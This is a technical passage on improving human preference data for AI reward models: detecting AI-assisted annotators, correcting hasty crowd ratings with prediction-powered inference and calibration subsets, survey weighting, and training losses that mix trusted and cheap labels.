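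Rilla and colleagues found that written answers separated agents from people best, but they compared group averages, and identifying a single respondent is harder. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that text detectors easily recognized plain AI answers but did little better than chance when an agent imitated a whole person. Combining several clues about a respondent's behaviour worked better. A video question may help for now. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test that 98% of people on Prolific passed, compared with 17% of agents.

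### Finding AI users from clicks alone

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check ratings that come without any text, by looking for agreement between annotators that AI use cannot explain. The collector first has an AI model answer the same questions, then sorts the questions by the model's answers.

For example, on the questions where the AI prefers answer A, 70% of human choices might also be A. Two attentive annotators might agree 75% of the time when they judge the same question. If the collector compares one person's choice on one question with the other's choice on a different one of these questions, they will agree 58% of the time by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). The score is the difference, or 17 points. An annotator who copies the AI always chooses A on these questions, so they agree with an attentive annotator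 70% of the time whether or not the questions match, and their score is zero.

The researchers tested this on the MultiPref comparisons by replacing some annotators with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, chose at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. The method would score a real annotator higher than a cheater 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for older methods.

The test assumed that all the original annotators were honest, and the method works best when the collector uses the same AI model as the cheaters. It also needs several people to judge each item, so it can't be used on PRISM. Because it gives higher scores to people who agree with others, sincere annotators with unusual tastes could score as low as cheaters. Removing everyone with a low score would bring back the selection bias that other kinds of filtering cause. A low score is a good reason to look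 more closely at someone's work, but not enough reason to discard it.

### Faults of the laboratory

Supervising people in a laboratory largely prevents them from using AI, but laboratories introduce other errors. The first is that the task can be artificial. In PluriHarms, an online study with a laboratory's level of control, people judged how harmful a prompt was without seeing any answer to it. The ratings can therefore be used for any model, but a worrying prompt can get a safe answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was more realistic because people judged answers to their own questions. But the researchers had an AI model pick the 15 pairs of answers out of 100 in which memory made the most difference, so participants saw personal details matter more often than they would in ordinary use.

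Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find. Someone who realizes that a study is about flattery may start rating flattering answers lower, even though they would enjoy them at home. Westwood's agent could infer a researcher's hypothesis from the survey and give answers that supported it, and an attentive person could presumably do the same. Being watched may matter less, since the Caltech students answered much the same way with researchers in the room. To limit guessing, collectors can mix the important comparisons with unrelated ones. They can also ask people at the end what they thought the study was about. The instructions in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* avoided suggesting that more personal answers were better.

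The hardest fault to notice is the influence of the research team's own view of the subject on the ratings. For instance, participants at Telefónica read guidelines beforehand, which may have shaped their ratings. PluriHarms used a question about the weather in Seattle as its example of a harmless prompt and a prompt about trafficking children as its example of maximum harm. Such an extreme example may make a moderately harmful request seem milder than it otherwise would.

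Careful participants may follow such cues more closely than careless ones, so recruiting more careful participants would not help. To test for the problem, a collector can have a second team, preferably one with different views, write its own instructions and examples for the same answers. The collector then randomly assigns each participant to one of the two versions. If the two groups give clearly different ratings, the gap shows how much the result depends on who designed the study.

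## Designing a calibration subset

A collector can keep all the suspect ratings and use a calibration subset to measure how far off they are. The collector then uses the average gap between the careful judgments and the quick ratings to correct the whole dataset.

The earlier invented example concerned answers that suggest a treatment without first sending the user to a doctor. Adults would accept 50% of these answers after careful thought, but quick ratings by a website's visitors average 62%. Suppose the developer now has 40,000 of these quick ratings, each for a different answer.

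### Correcting 40,000 ratings with 400

The developer draws 400 of the 40,000 answers at random. Then 400 adults, chosen at random from the whole population, judge one answer each and take their time over it. Every answer in the subset has two judgments as a result.

| | Careful judge accepts | Careful judge objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor accepted | 189 | 51 | 240 |
| Visitor objected | 11 | 149 | 160 |
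| Total | 200 | 200 | 400 |

The visitors accepted 60% of these answers and the careful judges 50%, so the quick ratings are about 10 points too high. Subtracting 10 points from the visitors' overall rate of 62% gives an estimate of 52%.

Simply pooling all 40,400 judgments would give 61.9%, because only one in a hundred is careful. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that adding a few reliable human labels to many biased AI labels in training data does not generally remove the bias.

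Statisticians call this correction *prediction-powered inference* (PPI). Its general form is

estimate = mean of (λ × quick) over all items + mean of (careful − λ × quick) over the subset

The number λ sets how much the quick ratings count. With λ = 1 the formula gives the 52% above, and with λ = 0 it ignores the quick ratings and gives 50%. Rearranging it shows what the quick ratings contribute:

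estimate = 50% + λ × (62% − 60%)

The careful judgments determine the overall level of the estimate, and the quick ratings only adjust it for luck in drawing the subset. Visitors liked the 400 answers slightly less than the full set, so careful judges would probably have liked the full set slightly more than they liked these 400. Here the adjustment happens to move the estimate away from the truth, but over many repetitions it brings estimates closer.

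The crowd's bias cancels because it enters the formula twice with opposite signs. Let c and q be the average careful judgment and the average quick rating that the developer would get over many repetitions. The first part of the formula then averages λq and the second averages c − λq, so their sum is c. This holds whether q is 62% or 90%, and for any fixed λ.

The correction also makes the estimate more precise. The 400 careful judgments alone give a standard error of 0.5/√400, or 2.5 percentage points. With λ = 1, the standard error depends mainly on how much the difference between the two judgments varies from answer to answer. In the table, the difference is zero for 338 answers, −1 for 51 and +1 for 11, so its standard deviation is 0.38 and the standard error is 0.38/√400, or 1.9 points. Chance error in the 40,000 quick ratings adds almost nothing to this.

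### A method from survey sampling

Angelopoulos, now Arena's chief executive, and colleagues introduced PPI under that name in 2023, but the formula is much older. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that PPI with λ = 1 is identical to an estimator that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published for surveys in 1976. PPI++, the version with an adjustable λ, matches another survey method, the generalized regression estimator. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) draws the same connection and adds that the method is also a form of *control variates*, a way to reduce chance error using a related quantity.

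This history is useful because survey statisticians have long studied how to take a cheap measurement of a large sample and an expensive one of a random subset, and have worked out how large the subset should be and which items it should include. Research on PPI has added ways to estimate quantities other than averages, and software that is easier to use.

Most recent work uses AI predictions as the cheap measurement. For instance, *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) treats human participants as the gold standard and AI predictions of their behaviour as extra information. The algebra works equally well for hasty human ratings. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) applies it to any two sources of ratings where one is cheaper and less accurate than the other.

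### How much quick ratings add

The value of the quick ratings depends on their correlation with the careful judgments, which is 0.7 in the example. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the λ that minimizes the standard error:

λ = covariance of careful and quick / ((1 + n/N) × variance of quick)

where n is the number of careful judgments and N the number of quick ratings. In the example this is about 0.71. The estimate becomes 51.4%, with a standard error of 1.8 points. When N is much larger than n, the careful judgments do the work of about n/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. The table applies the exact version of this formula to the example.

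| Correlation | Best λ | 400 careful judgments are worth, at the best λ | At λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 400 | 230 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 440 | 290 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 530 | 410 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 780 | 670 |

With λ = 1, weakly related ratings make the estimate worse than the careful judgments alone, because subtracting them adds more noise than it removes. A well-chosen λ avoids this loss, but ratings that have a correlation of 0.3 with the careful judgments still help only as much as collecting 10% more of those judgments.

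A correlation of 0.7 between one person's quick rating and another's careful judgment is optimistic. The two would have to agree on about 85% of answers, and people often agree less than that about what a chatbot should say. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises researchers who use AI judges to aim for a squared correlation of at least 0.4, or a correlation of about 0.63, at which the effective sample becomes about 1.5 times as large.

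Many real predictions fall short of that. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) predicted 83 opinion and health outcomes in two large American surveys from people's personal characteristics. When estimating averages, models trained on survey data increased the effective sample size by about 7% to 12%, and language models increased it by less. A quick rating of the answer itself should be a better predictor than someone's age and income, but a collector needs to measure the correlation before counting on a large gain.

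One way to raise the correlation is to average several quick ratings of each answer. Suppose a single quick rating has a correlation of 0.4 with a careful judgment, and two quick ratings of the same answer also have a correlation of 0.4. If the 40,000 quick ratings cover 40,000 answers, they make the 400 careful judgments as informative as about 475 would be alone. If they cover 8,000 answers with five ratings each, the correlation rises to 0.55 and the equivalent number rises to about 565. Averaging helps here because the quick ratings are used to predict what a careful judge would say about each answer. If they were used to estimate the average directly, one rating per answer would be best.

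### When the careful judges are students

Suppose the developer saves money by having the 20 students from the laboratory judge the subset, with 20 answers each. The students average 42%, so with λ = 1 the corrected figure is

62% + (42% − 60%) = 44%

The true figure is still 50%. The correction has replaced the crowd's error with the students' error. With more answers and more students like these, the estimate would settle at 42%.

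The estimate would also look much more precise than it is. If the developer treated the 400 judgments as independent, the standard error would again be about 1.9 points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 40% to 48%, which excludes the true value. After accounting for the design effect, the developer would get a standard error of 4.2 points from the students' judgments alone. The quick ratings lower it only to about 3.9, because they help predict which answers a judge will accept but not how strict that judge is.

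### What has to be true for the correction to work

Over many repetitions, the estimate settles at

careful average on the subset + λ × (quick average over all items − quick average on the subset)

This equals the figure the developer wants only if the careful average on the subset is right for the full set of items and the two quick averages match.

The careful average will be right only if the careful judges answer the developer's question and represent the target population. If the instructions make their ratings 5 points too strict, the corrected estimate will also be 5 points too strict. The careful judges also shouldn't see the quick ratings, which could pull their judgments towards the crowd's and make the gap between the two sets of ratings look smaller than it is.

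The quick rating doesn't have to ask the same question as the careful judgment or use the same scale. For example, a thumbs-up could help estimate the average price that careful judges put on a better answer. The tuned formula can also use a quick rating that tends to be wrong in a consistent direction. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, point out that even a score that falls when careful judgments rise can reduce the error, because λ can be negative.

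Quick ratings need to work the same way inside and outside the subset. If the website changes its rating buttons halfway through and the subset comes only from the first half, the gap measured there will be wrong for the second half. Mozer gives a similar warning about AI judges, which companies may update without notice.

Random selection makes the two quick averages match, apart from chance. Sending the careful judges the most disputed answers, because those seem to need the most attention, can skew the correction. Suppose the crowd is 25 points too generous about disputed answers but only 10 points too generous overall. A subset of disputed answers would lower the crowd's 62% to 37%, when the correct figure is 52%. Collectors can still include more of some kinds of answers if they know each answer's chance of selection and weight the results to compensate.

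A randomly drawn subset can stop being random if people drop out. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) note in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* that 104 of the 1,500 people in PRISM filled in the opening survey but gave no ratings. In DICES, a dataset on chatbot safety, the researchers excluded 19 of 123 raters for failing attention checks. If careful judges skip the most upsetting answers, the completed judgments no longer come from a random subset.

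Comparing the quick ratings inside and outside the subset gives a partial check. In the example, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 2.4 points, so 60% against 62% is no cause for concern. A difference of 10 points would suggest a faulty draw or many missing judgments. But the check doesn't test the careful judges, so the student subset would pass it easily.

### Comparing two styles of answer

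A single correction can fail when the quick ratings are more wrong about some answers than others. Suppose half the answers are friendly in tone and half are plain, and hurried readers overrate the friendly ones more.

| | Friendly answers | Plain answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quick ratings | 63% | 57% |
| Careful judgments | 48% | 52% |
| After one correction of 10 points for both | 53% | 47% |
| After separate corrections of 15 and 5 points | 48% | 52% |

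The shared correction gets the overall average right but leaves the friendly answers 6 points ahead, although careful judges put them 4 points behind. Mozer proves that the error in this comparison equals the difference between the two gaps, here 15 − 5, or 10 points. Collecting more judgments from careful judges doesn't reduce this error, but correcting each style separately fixes it.

Separate corrections for each style require a larger subset. With 200 careful judgments per style, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 3.8 points, which is too large to establish a 4-point lead.

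Comparing both styles on the same prompts can help, since some prompts get poor ratings whatever the style. Gao and colleagues studied this design for comparing machine translation systems and found it generally more efficient than using separate prompts. For each text, there are two differences between the systems, one in careful judges' ratings and one in cheap scores. The squared correlation between these differences is roughly the fraction of human judgments saved, so a value of 0.4 means about 40% fewer judgments.

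Quick ratings can correlate well with careful judgments overall and still be of little use for comparing two models. Raters might notice that answers about headaches are less risky than answers about chest pain, but not whether a friendly or a plain answer to the same question is better. A developer choosing between two models should therefore measure how well the difference in quick ratings between the models' answers to each question correlates with the difference in careful judgments.

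### Using people as the units

In the example, different people make the two judgments, and the developer matches the judgments by answer. This doesn't work for estimating what share of people prefer answer A to answer B, because with only one pair of answers, the quick ratings have nothing to predict.

The units then have to be people. If 40,000 visitors vote on A and B, the developer can draw 400 of them at random and ask each for a more careful judgment on the same pair. That judgment could be a choice made after checking the facts, or repeated comparisons that show how strongly the person feels. With a good measure of strength, the corrected estimate would approach the visitors' average utility even if most of them voted for the option with the lower average.

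This design corrects for how visitors answered, but not for differences between visitors and the general population. The error that remains can show how much those differences matter. Suppose that visitors average 62% in quick ratings and 55% in careful judgments of the same answers, while a random sample of adults averages 50%. Haste would then account for about 7 points of the crowd's 12-point error, and the kind of people who visit the site would account for the other 5.

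### How large the subset should be

The answer depends on the smallest difference that the developer needs to detect. For the usual 5% significance level and a statistical power of 80%, Chen, Guo and Li's results give

careful judgments needed ≈ (1 − ρ²) × σ² × (2.8 / Δ)²

where Δ is the difference and σ is the standard deviation of the careful judgments. To distinguish 55% approval from 50%, a developer needs about 785 careful judgments without quick ratings and about 400 with quick ratings that have a correlation of 0.7.

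The approximation assumes an unlimited supply of quick ratings. Chen, Guo and Li's full formula gives 404 careful judgments for 40,000 quick ratings and 474 for 2,000. Once the quick ratings greatly outnumber the careful judgments, adding more quick ratings has almost no effect on the result.

If the developer has to pay for both kinds, there is a best way to divide the money. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) derives it for a fixed budget. With λ = 1 and a simple average, it amounts to

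n / N = √( (variance of careful − quick) / (variance of quick) × (cost of quick) / (cost of careful) )

*Multiply robust estimation of causal effects using linked data* (2023) describes the same square-root relationship between cost and relative subset size for two-stage samples in general. If careful judgments become four times as expensive, the subset should be half as large relative to the rest.

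Suppose that a careful judgment costs $5, a quick rating costs 10 cents, and the developer has $6,000.

| Plan | Careful judgments | Quick ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful judgments only | 1,200 | 0 | 1.4 points |
| The split in the example | 400 | 40,000 | 1.9 points |
| The best split | about 1,020 | about 9,140 | 1.3 points |
| Quick ratings already exist | 1,200 | 40,000 | 1.1 points |

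The split in the example is worse than spending the whole budget on careful judgments. The best split is only slightly better than careful judgments alone, even though quick ratings have a correlation of 0.7 with them and cost a fiftieth as much. For estimating a single average, a calibration subset is most useful to someone who already has the quick ratings or needs them anyway to train a reward model.

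To use these formulas, the developer needs to know the variances and the correlation in advance. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* suggests spending a small part of the budget on a pilot to estimate the variances. For surveys with many questions, *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) instead uses earlier surveys that collected both human answers and AI predictions to forecast which new questions the AI will predict badly. It then assigns more human respondents to those questions.

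### Which items to judge carefully

Some items within a subset need a larger number of careful judgments than others. The statistician Jerzy Neyman's 1934 rule assigns judgments to each group of items in proportion to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) derives the equivalent rule for PPI, which uses the standard deviation of the difference between the careful and quick judgments.

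Suppose that 80% of the answers concern minor complaints, where this standard deviation is 0.3, and 20% concern serious illness, where it is 0.6. Multiplying each group's share by its standard deviation gives 0.24 and 0.12, so minor complaints should get two-thirds of the 400 careful judgments (267) and serious illness one-third (133). A simple random draw would give about 320 and 80. The developer estimates the gap separately for each group, then averages the two gaps with weights of 80% and 20%.

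This reduces the standard error only from 1.9 to 1.8 points. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* likewise finds that the benefit of choosing items this way depends on how unevenly the cheap ratings' errors are spread. In the example, a better reason to include more answers about serious illness is that the developer may want a separate, reliable figure for them.

The rule is about how much the error varies, not how large it is. If visitors rated every answer on one topic exactly 20 points too high, a few careful judgments would be enough to measure the error.

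### When the subset is too small

The developer usually estimates λ from the subset itself, and in a small subset that estimate can be poor. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out when this does more harm than good. If both kinds of judgment follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the quick ratings improve the estimate only when the size of their correlation exceeds

1 / √(n − 2)

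The threshold is 0.24 with 20 careful judgments and 0.05 with 400. Yes-or-no judgments aren't normally distributed, but Mani and colleagues consider the formula a reasonable rule of thumb. They also give exact results for other distributions.

Small subsets can also produce misleading confidence intervals, because the developer picks the λ that makes the error look smallest in the subset and then reports the error from the same data. In a test on biological data with 20 reliable labels and a correlation of 0.81, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the reliable labels alone.

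*Cross-fitting* avoids this by splitting the subset in two. The developer estimates λ on each half, applies it to the other half, and averages the two results. Each λ comes from only half as many judgments, so the threshold rises to 1/√(n/2 − 2), which is 0.35 with 20 careful judgments and 0.07 with 400. With a few hundred independent judgments, estimating λ loses little precision. The 20 students' 400 judgments aren't independent enough for this, since they come from so few people.

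### Weighting the people who answered

A random sample of adults is hard to get. Suppose the developer instead recruits 400 careful judges through a platform, and 280 of them are under 50, although only half of the country's adults are. The younger judges accept 56% of the answers and the older ones 44%. The simple average is 52.4%, which gives the younger group too much weight.

*Poststratification* corrects this by averaging each group separately and then weighting the groups by their share of the population. Here it gives 0.5 × 56% + 0.5 × 44%, or 50%. But half of the result now depends on 120 people, so the 400 judgments are only as informative as about 336 from a sample with the right age balance.

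Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, used weighting of this kind to rank 28 AI models. They work for Prolific, which recruited the 23,404 British and American participants. Each participant talked to two anonymous models at once, for at least three turns, and then chose a winner or a tie. The researchers estimated an overall score for each model, plus adjustments for how people of different ages, ethnicities and political affiliations rated it. A model's score for the whole population is

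overall score + (average age adjustment + average ethnicity adjustment + average political adjustment) / √3

where each average weights the groups by their population shares.

Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. One Mistral model, for example, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. Weighting by age could therefore change a ranking based on a young crowd.

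The formula adds the adjustments together, so it can't represent a preference particular to one combination of traits, such as the pattern Rastogi and colleagues found among young Black raters. Petrova and colleagues also left out gender, education and income. Weighting can't correct for differences between older people on Prolific and older people who would never join, either. Similarly, reweighting the Caltech students by race hardly raised their average generosity.

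### Correcting both kinds of error together

Weighting deals with who answered, and the calibration subset with how they answered. Wei and Zhu combine the two by using weighted averages in both parts of the PPI formula:

estimate = weighted mean of quick over all items + weighted mean of (careful − quick) over the subset

Suppose the visitors accepted 60% of the answers that each age group judged. The gap is then 4 points for the younger careful judges and 16 for the older ones. Without weights, the average gap is 7.6 points and the corrected estimate is 54.4%. If each age group counts for half, the average gap is 10 points and the estimate is 52%, the same as with a random sample.

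In this design, only the careful judges' ratings need to be weighted by age. It doesn't matter if the visitors are mostly young, because the peculiarities in their ratings cancel out as long as the same kind of visitor rated the answers inside and outside the subset. This is especially useful when the quick ratings come from anonymous people whose ages nobody recorded.

The items may need weights too. If serious illness is the subject of half of the 40,000 answers but only a fifth of the answers that users see, the developer should give the answers about illness less weight in both parts of the formula. Wei and Zhu's application also needs weights in both parts, because their larger file is itself a sample of people and the correction is valid only if both files represent the same population after weighting.

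Weights are harder to calculate when raters and answers both differ from the target in many ways. Guerdan and colleagues propose a *doubly robust* method for this. It trains a model to predict human ratings from the rater's characteristics, the content and the rating an AI model gives when imitating such a rater. It then averages these predictions over the target population and adds a weighted average of the prediction errors among the people who did answer. Raters and content get more weight if they are rare in the data but common in the target, or if their ratings are often missing. Roughly, the estimate is valid if either the predictions or the weights are good enough.

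The researchers tested this on two partly simulated datasets. One used conversations from PRISM, which GPT-5 rated from 1 to 100 in place of human raters. The other used real safety ratings from DICES on a scale of 1 to 4. In both, they deliberately made the available raters and conversations differ from the target.

| Method | Average error, PRISM | 95% intervals containing the truth, PRISM | Average error, DICES | 95% intervals containing the truth, DICES |
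|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| PPI with a tuned λ | 1.03 | 0% | 0.06 | 1% |
| Doubly robust | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

Ordinary PPI's intervals almost never contained the true value. Its estimates were off by only about one point on average on the 100-point scale, but its intervals were about one point wide in total. They accounted for chance but not for the mismatch between the data and the target. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) notes that PPI assumes the two sets of data come from the same distribution.

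The 25-point error from weighting alone shows how inaccurate weights can be when they depend on the text of a conversation as well as on a few traits of the rater. A handful of unusual conversations can receive very large weights. Guerdan and colleagues got their best results by estimating each weight directly, instead of estimating how common each combination was and how often ratings were missing, then dividing one by the other.

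These tests can't show how well the method handles an unforeseen difference between raters and the target population, because the researchers created the differences themselves. The method also assumes that people in the sample would, on average, rate content the same way as people outside it with the same recorded characteristics. That would be false for students who differ from other adults in ways nobody recorded. And if none of the careful judges is over 60, the developer has no judgments to weight up to represent people of that age.

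## Training on combined data and testing the result

A developer can correct an average by subtracting one number, but subtracting the same number from every score in a reward model would change nothing, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores. The correction has to vary with the prompt and the answer, and nobody can measure a separate gap for everything a chatbot might write.

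### How training finds the remaining errors

An answer can get a high score because people would value it or because the reward model overrates it, and training favours it in either case. Suppose the true values of the possible answers to a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. Suppose the reward model's errors are also normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, average zero, and are unrelated to the true values.

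| Answers to choose from | Average score of the top-scoring answer | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

Half of the apparent gain is error, even though the reward model is right on average. A wider search still finds better answers in this example. But if the reward model overrates flattery, the error could grow while the true value of the answers falls.

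Training also changes the answers the model writes, so a gap measured on its early answers may no longer apply to the finished model.

### A training loss anchored to trusted labels

*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines a few trusted labels with many cheap ones from an AI model and builds the correction into every step of training.

As in ordinary training, each label pushes the scores of answers A and B in one direction or the other. If the AI label favors A and the human label favors B, the two pushes differ by exactly 1, whatever the current scores are. Each push also has a direction, called a *gradient*, which specifies how to change every adjustable number in the model being trained. Averaging the differences over pairs with both labels therefore shows which way the AI labels are steering that model, as well as how often they are wrong.

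At each step the method computes three average gradients. T comes from the trusted labels, Q₁ from cheap labels on the same pairs, and Q₂ from cheap labels on other pairs. It then updates the model by

a × T + b × Q₂ + (1 − a − b) × Q₁

When a = 1, this is PPI applied to gradients, and the cheap labels' bias cancels out. PP-SSL, an earlier method, always sets a = 1 and tunes only b. When a = 0 and b = 1, the model learns only from the cheap labels. When a is between 0 and 1, a fraction 1 − a of those labels' bias remains.

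Frankel and colleagues accept some bias because a handful of trusted labels gives a noisy gradient, and adding cheap labels can't remove all of that noise. When cheap labels are plentiful, the value of a that minimizes the expected squared error of a step is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the cheap labels' bias, n is the number of trusted labels in the step, and S is the variation in the trusted gradient that cheap labels cannot predict. If B² equals S/n, then a is 0.5 and the expected squared error is half the lowest that an unbiased method could achieve. With four times as many trusted labels, a rises to 0.8.

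The developer doesn't know B, so the method splits each batch of trusted labels in two. The reinforcement learning version compares the gradient from each half with the gradient from cheap labels. It treats a difference that points the same way in both halves as bias, and the rest as chance.

One objection is that noise from different steps can partly cancel out, while bias recurs at every step. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee leaves this bias in place and describe a variant that gradually removes it.

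### What the tests of ABC-Align found

For the main test of reward models, the researchers trained only the scoring layer of a three-billion-parameter Llama model on a dataset of about 80,000 preferences. They kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the original labels as trusted and used the rest as the cheap labels, after flipping 5% to 20% of them at random. When 1% of the labels were trusted and 20% of the rest were flipped, ABC-Align correctly predicted 77% of held-out preferences, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for training on the trusted labels alone.

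Randomly flipping labels is an easy test because the errors don't favour any kind of answer. The researchers therefore also used cheap labels from other models, whose mistakes were mostly about style, such as length and formatting. Trusted labels made up 5% of the data.

| Source of cheap labels | Agreement with trusted labels | Trusted only | All labels pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
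| Small Llama reward model | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Small Qwen reward model | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 reward model | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

The last row is odd because adding labels that are right half the time improved accuracy by five points, even though such labels contain almost no information about what people prefer. Some of ABC-Align's advantage may therefore come from chance, or from the added labels making training more stable when there are so few trusted ones. It is also odd that the second-best source of labels gave the best result.

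Gains were smaller when the researchers trained whole language models. With direct preference optimization and 5% trusted labels, accuracy was 72% for ABC-Align, 69% for PP-SSL, 67% for pooling and 64% for the trusted labels alone. These trusted labels came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI ratings, although Frankel and colleagues call them human. With reinforcement learning on school mathematics, where an answer key supplied the trusted labels, the model trained with ABC-Align solved 72.1% of new problems, about two points more than the model trained with PP-SSL.

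### When the trusted labels belong to different answers

ABC-Align assumes that the trusted and cheap pairs come from the same source. In practice, the trusted labels may belong to an older dataset with answers from other models. Xia and colleagues allow for this in a corrected version of direct preference optimization. The *loss* measures how badly the model fits a recorded choice, and training tries to reduce

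mean loss with cheap labels − weighted mean of (loss with cheap label − loss with trusted label)

The second mean covers only the trusted pairs. A pair's weight depends on how much more likely its answers are to come from the model that generated the cheap pairs than from the source of the trusted ones. If one answer is twice as likely and the other three times as likely, the pair has a weight of six.

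The researchers gave AI judges a different bias in each of three tasks. The judge of film reviews favoured whichever answer came first when the two were close, the judge of summaries favoured longer ones, and the judge of dialogue favoured answers it was likely to write itself. These judges agreed with the trusted labels on only 63% to 67% of pairs. Trusted labels made up 20% of the data.

| Task | All labels pooled | Corrected loss | Trusted labels throughout |
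|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The figures are win rates against a fixed set of comparison answers, judged by the source of the trusted labels. The correction closed 29% to 55% of the gap between pooling the labels and having trusted labels for all the data. With 5% trusted labels, it raised the win rate for summaries from 67.1% to 69.5%. The researchers report results for one trained model per method, so their margins of error don't include variation between training runs.

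Their second method, DIPO, is meant to avoid measuring the gap on outdated answers by updating the weights as the model changes. At each step the model writes new answers, an AI judge compares them with the starting model's answers, and the developer recalculates the weights on the trusted pairs to match what the model now tends to write. But Xia and colleagues limited the weights to between 0.8 and 1.25, so a trusted pair that had become ten times as relevant could count only a quarter more. Looser limits gave worse results.

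The DIPO results also show that the source of the trusted labels matters. For summaries and dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied these labels in place of people. With 30% trusted labels, DIPO's summaries did about as well as those of its uncorrected counterpart when Haiku judged them (68.2% against 67.9%), but worse when the judge was GPT-6 Luna, which had played no part in training (63.5% against 68.8%).

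### Losses that treat disagreement as error

Other methods need fewer trusted labels or none, but they make stronger assumptions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, assume that mistakes flip the same share η of all labels. Their loss for a recorded choice is

−log((exp(Δ) + a) / (exp(Δ) + 1)), with a = η / (1 − η)

where Δ is the chosen answer's current lead in points. If η is zero, this is the ordinary loss. If η is 20% and someone chooses an answer that is three points behind, the loss moves the scores with a strength of 0.12 instead of the usual 0.95.

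That helps if the choice was a mistake. But the derivation assumes that without mistakes everyone would prefer the same answer. If a religious user chose the less popular reply to a question about bereavement, that choice would count as a mistake, and it would matter less the better the model predicted the majority's view.

Weighting labels by confidence raises a similar concern. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) train a very small model on 30% of a dataset's human labels and use it to label the rest. A pair of responses that the small model scores one point apart gets a weight of 0.46, and a pair it scores three points apart gets 0.91. On Anthropic's HH data, a larger model trained with these weights did better than one trained on all the human labels.

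However, a reward model did the scoring, and each result comes from a single run. The method gives little weight to pairs on which the small model is unsure, which may include the pairs on which people disagree. It may therefore reflect the majority's taste more clearly, and a reward model would also tend to favour that taste.

### Sending each item to the source that suits it

A developer can decide in advance which items a person should label, instead of correcting cheap labels afterward. Suppose the AI model mislabels one kind of item 30% of the time, while a person mislabels it 10% of the time and costs 50 cents more per item. Asking the person is worthwhile if a wrong label does more than $2.50 of damage.

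Existing systems differ in how they decide which items people should label. The survey *From Selection to Generation* (2025) describes a design in which an AI model labels every item and explains its choices, a verifier checks the labels, and people redo the weak ones. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for online shopping data that chooses between a direct AI label, a more expensive one with reasoning, and human review. The router in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) sends items to an AI model by default, and to a person only for the few kinds of item on which people without expertise, but with internet access, clearly do better. Miranda and colleagues have also studied routing between people and AI models, which Frankel and colleagues describe as a way to make good use of a fixed budget for human labels.

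The largest example, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), combines routing with filtering. People verified fewer than 500,000 preference pairs, at 10 to 70 cents each, and an automatic process that built on their work curated tens of millions more. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting data hardly improved the reward model. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The project is strong evidence for careful checking, but it provides little evidence about whose values the result reflects, because fewer than 20 trained annotators did the human part.

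Routing works best when labels can be right or wrong. On questions of values, a router that learns where AI labels match the majority's will send those items to the AI model, and the minority's views on them will go unrecorded. With routing, people no longer judge a random subset of items, so a developer who wants to correct the AI labels later should also send people a small random share of all items.

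### From AI labels to crowd ratings

In most of these tests, the cheap labels came from AI models or were made by artificially flipping labels, and the trusted labels came from ordinary annotators, answer keys or other AI models. None of the tests used a laboratory study or interviews to correct crowd ratings.

The algebra also applies to crowd ratings, since it doesn't depend on who supplied either kind of label. The practical requirements are harder to meet with a crowd than with an AI model, which can label any pair on request. The crowd has to rate the trusted pairs too, under the same conditions as the other pairs.

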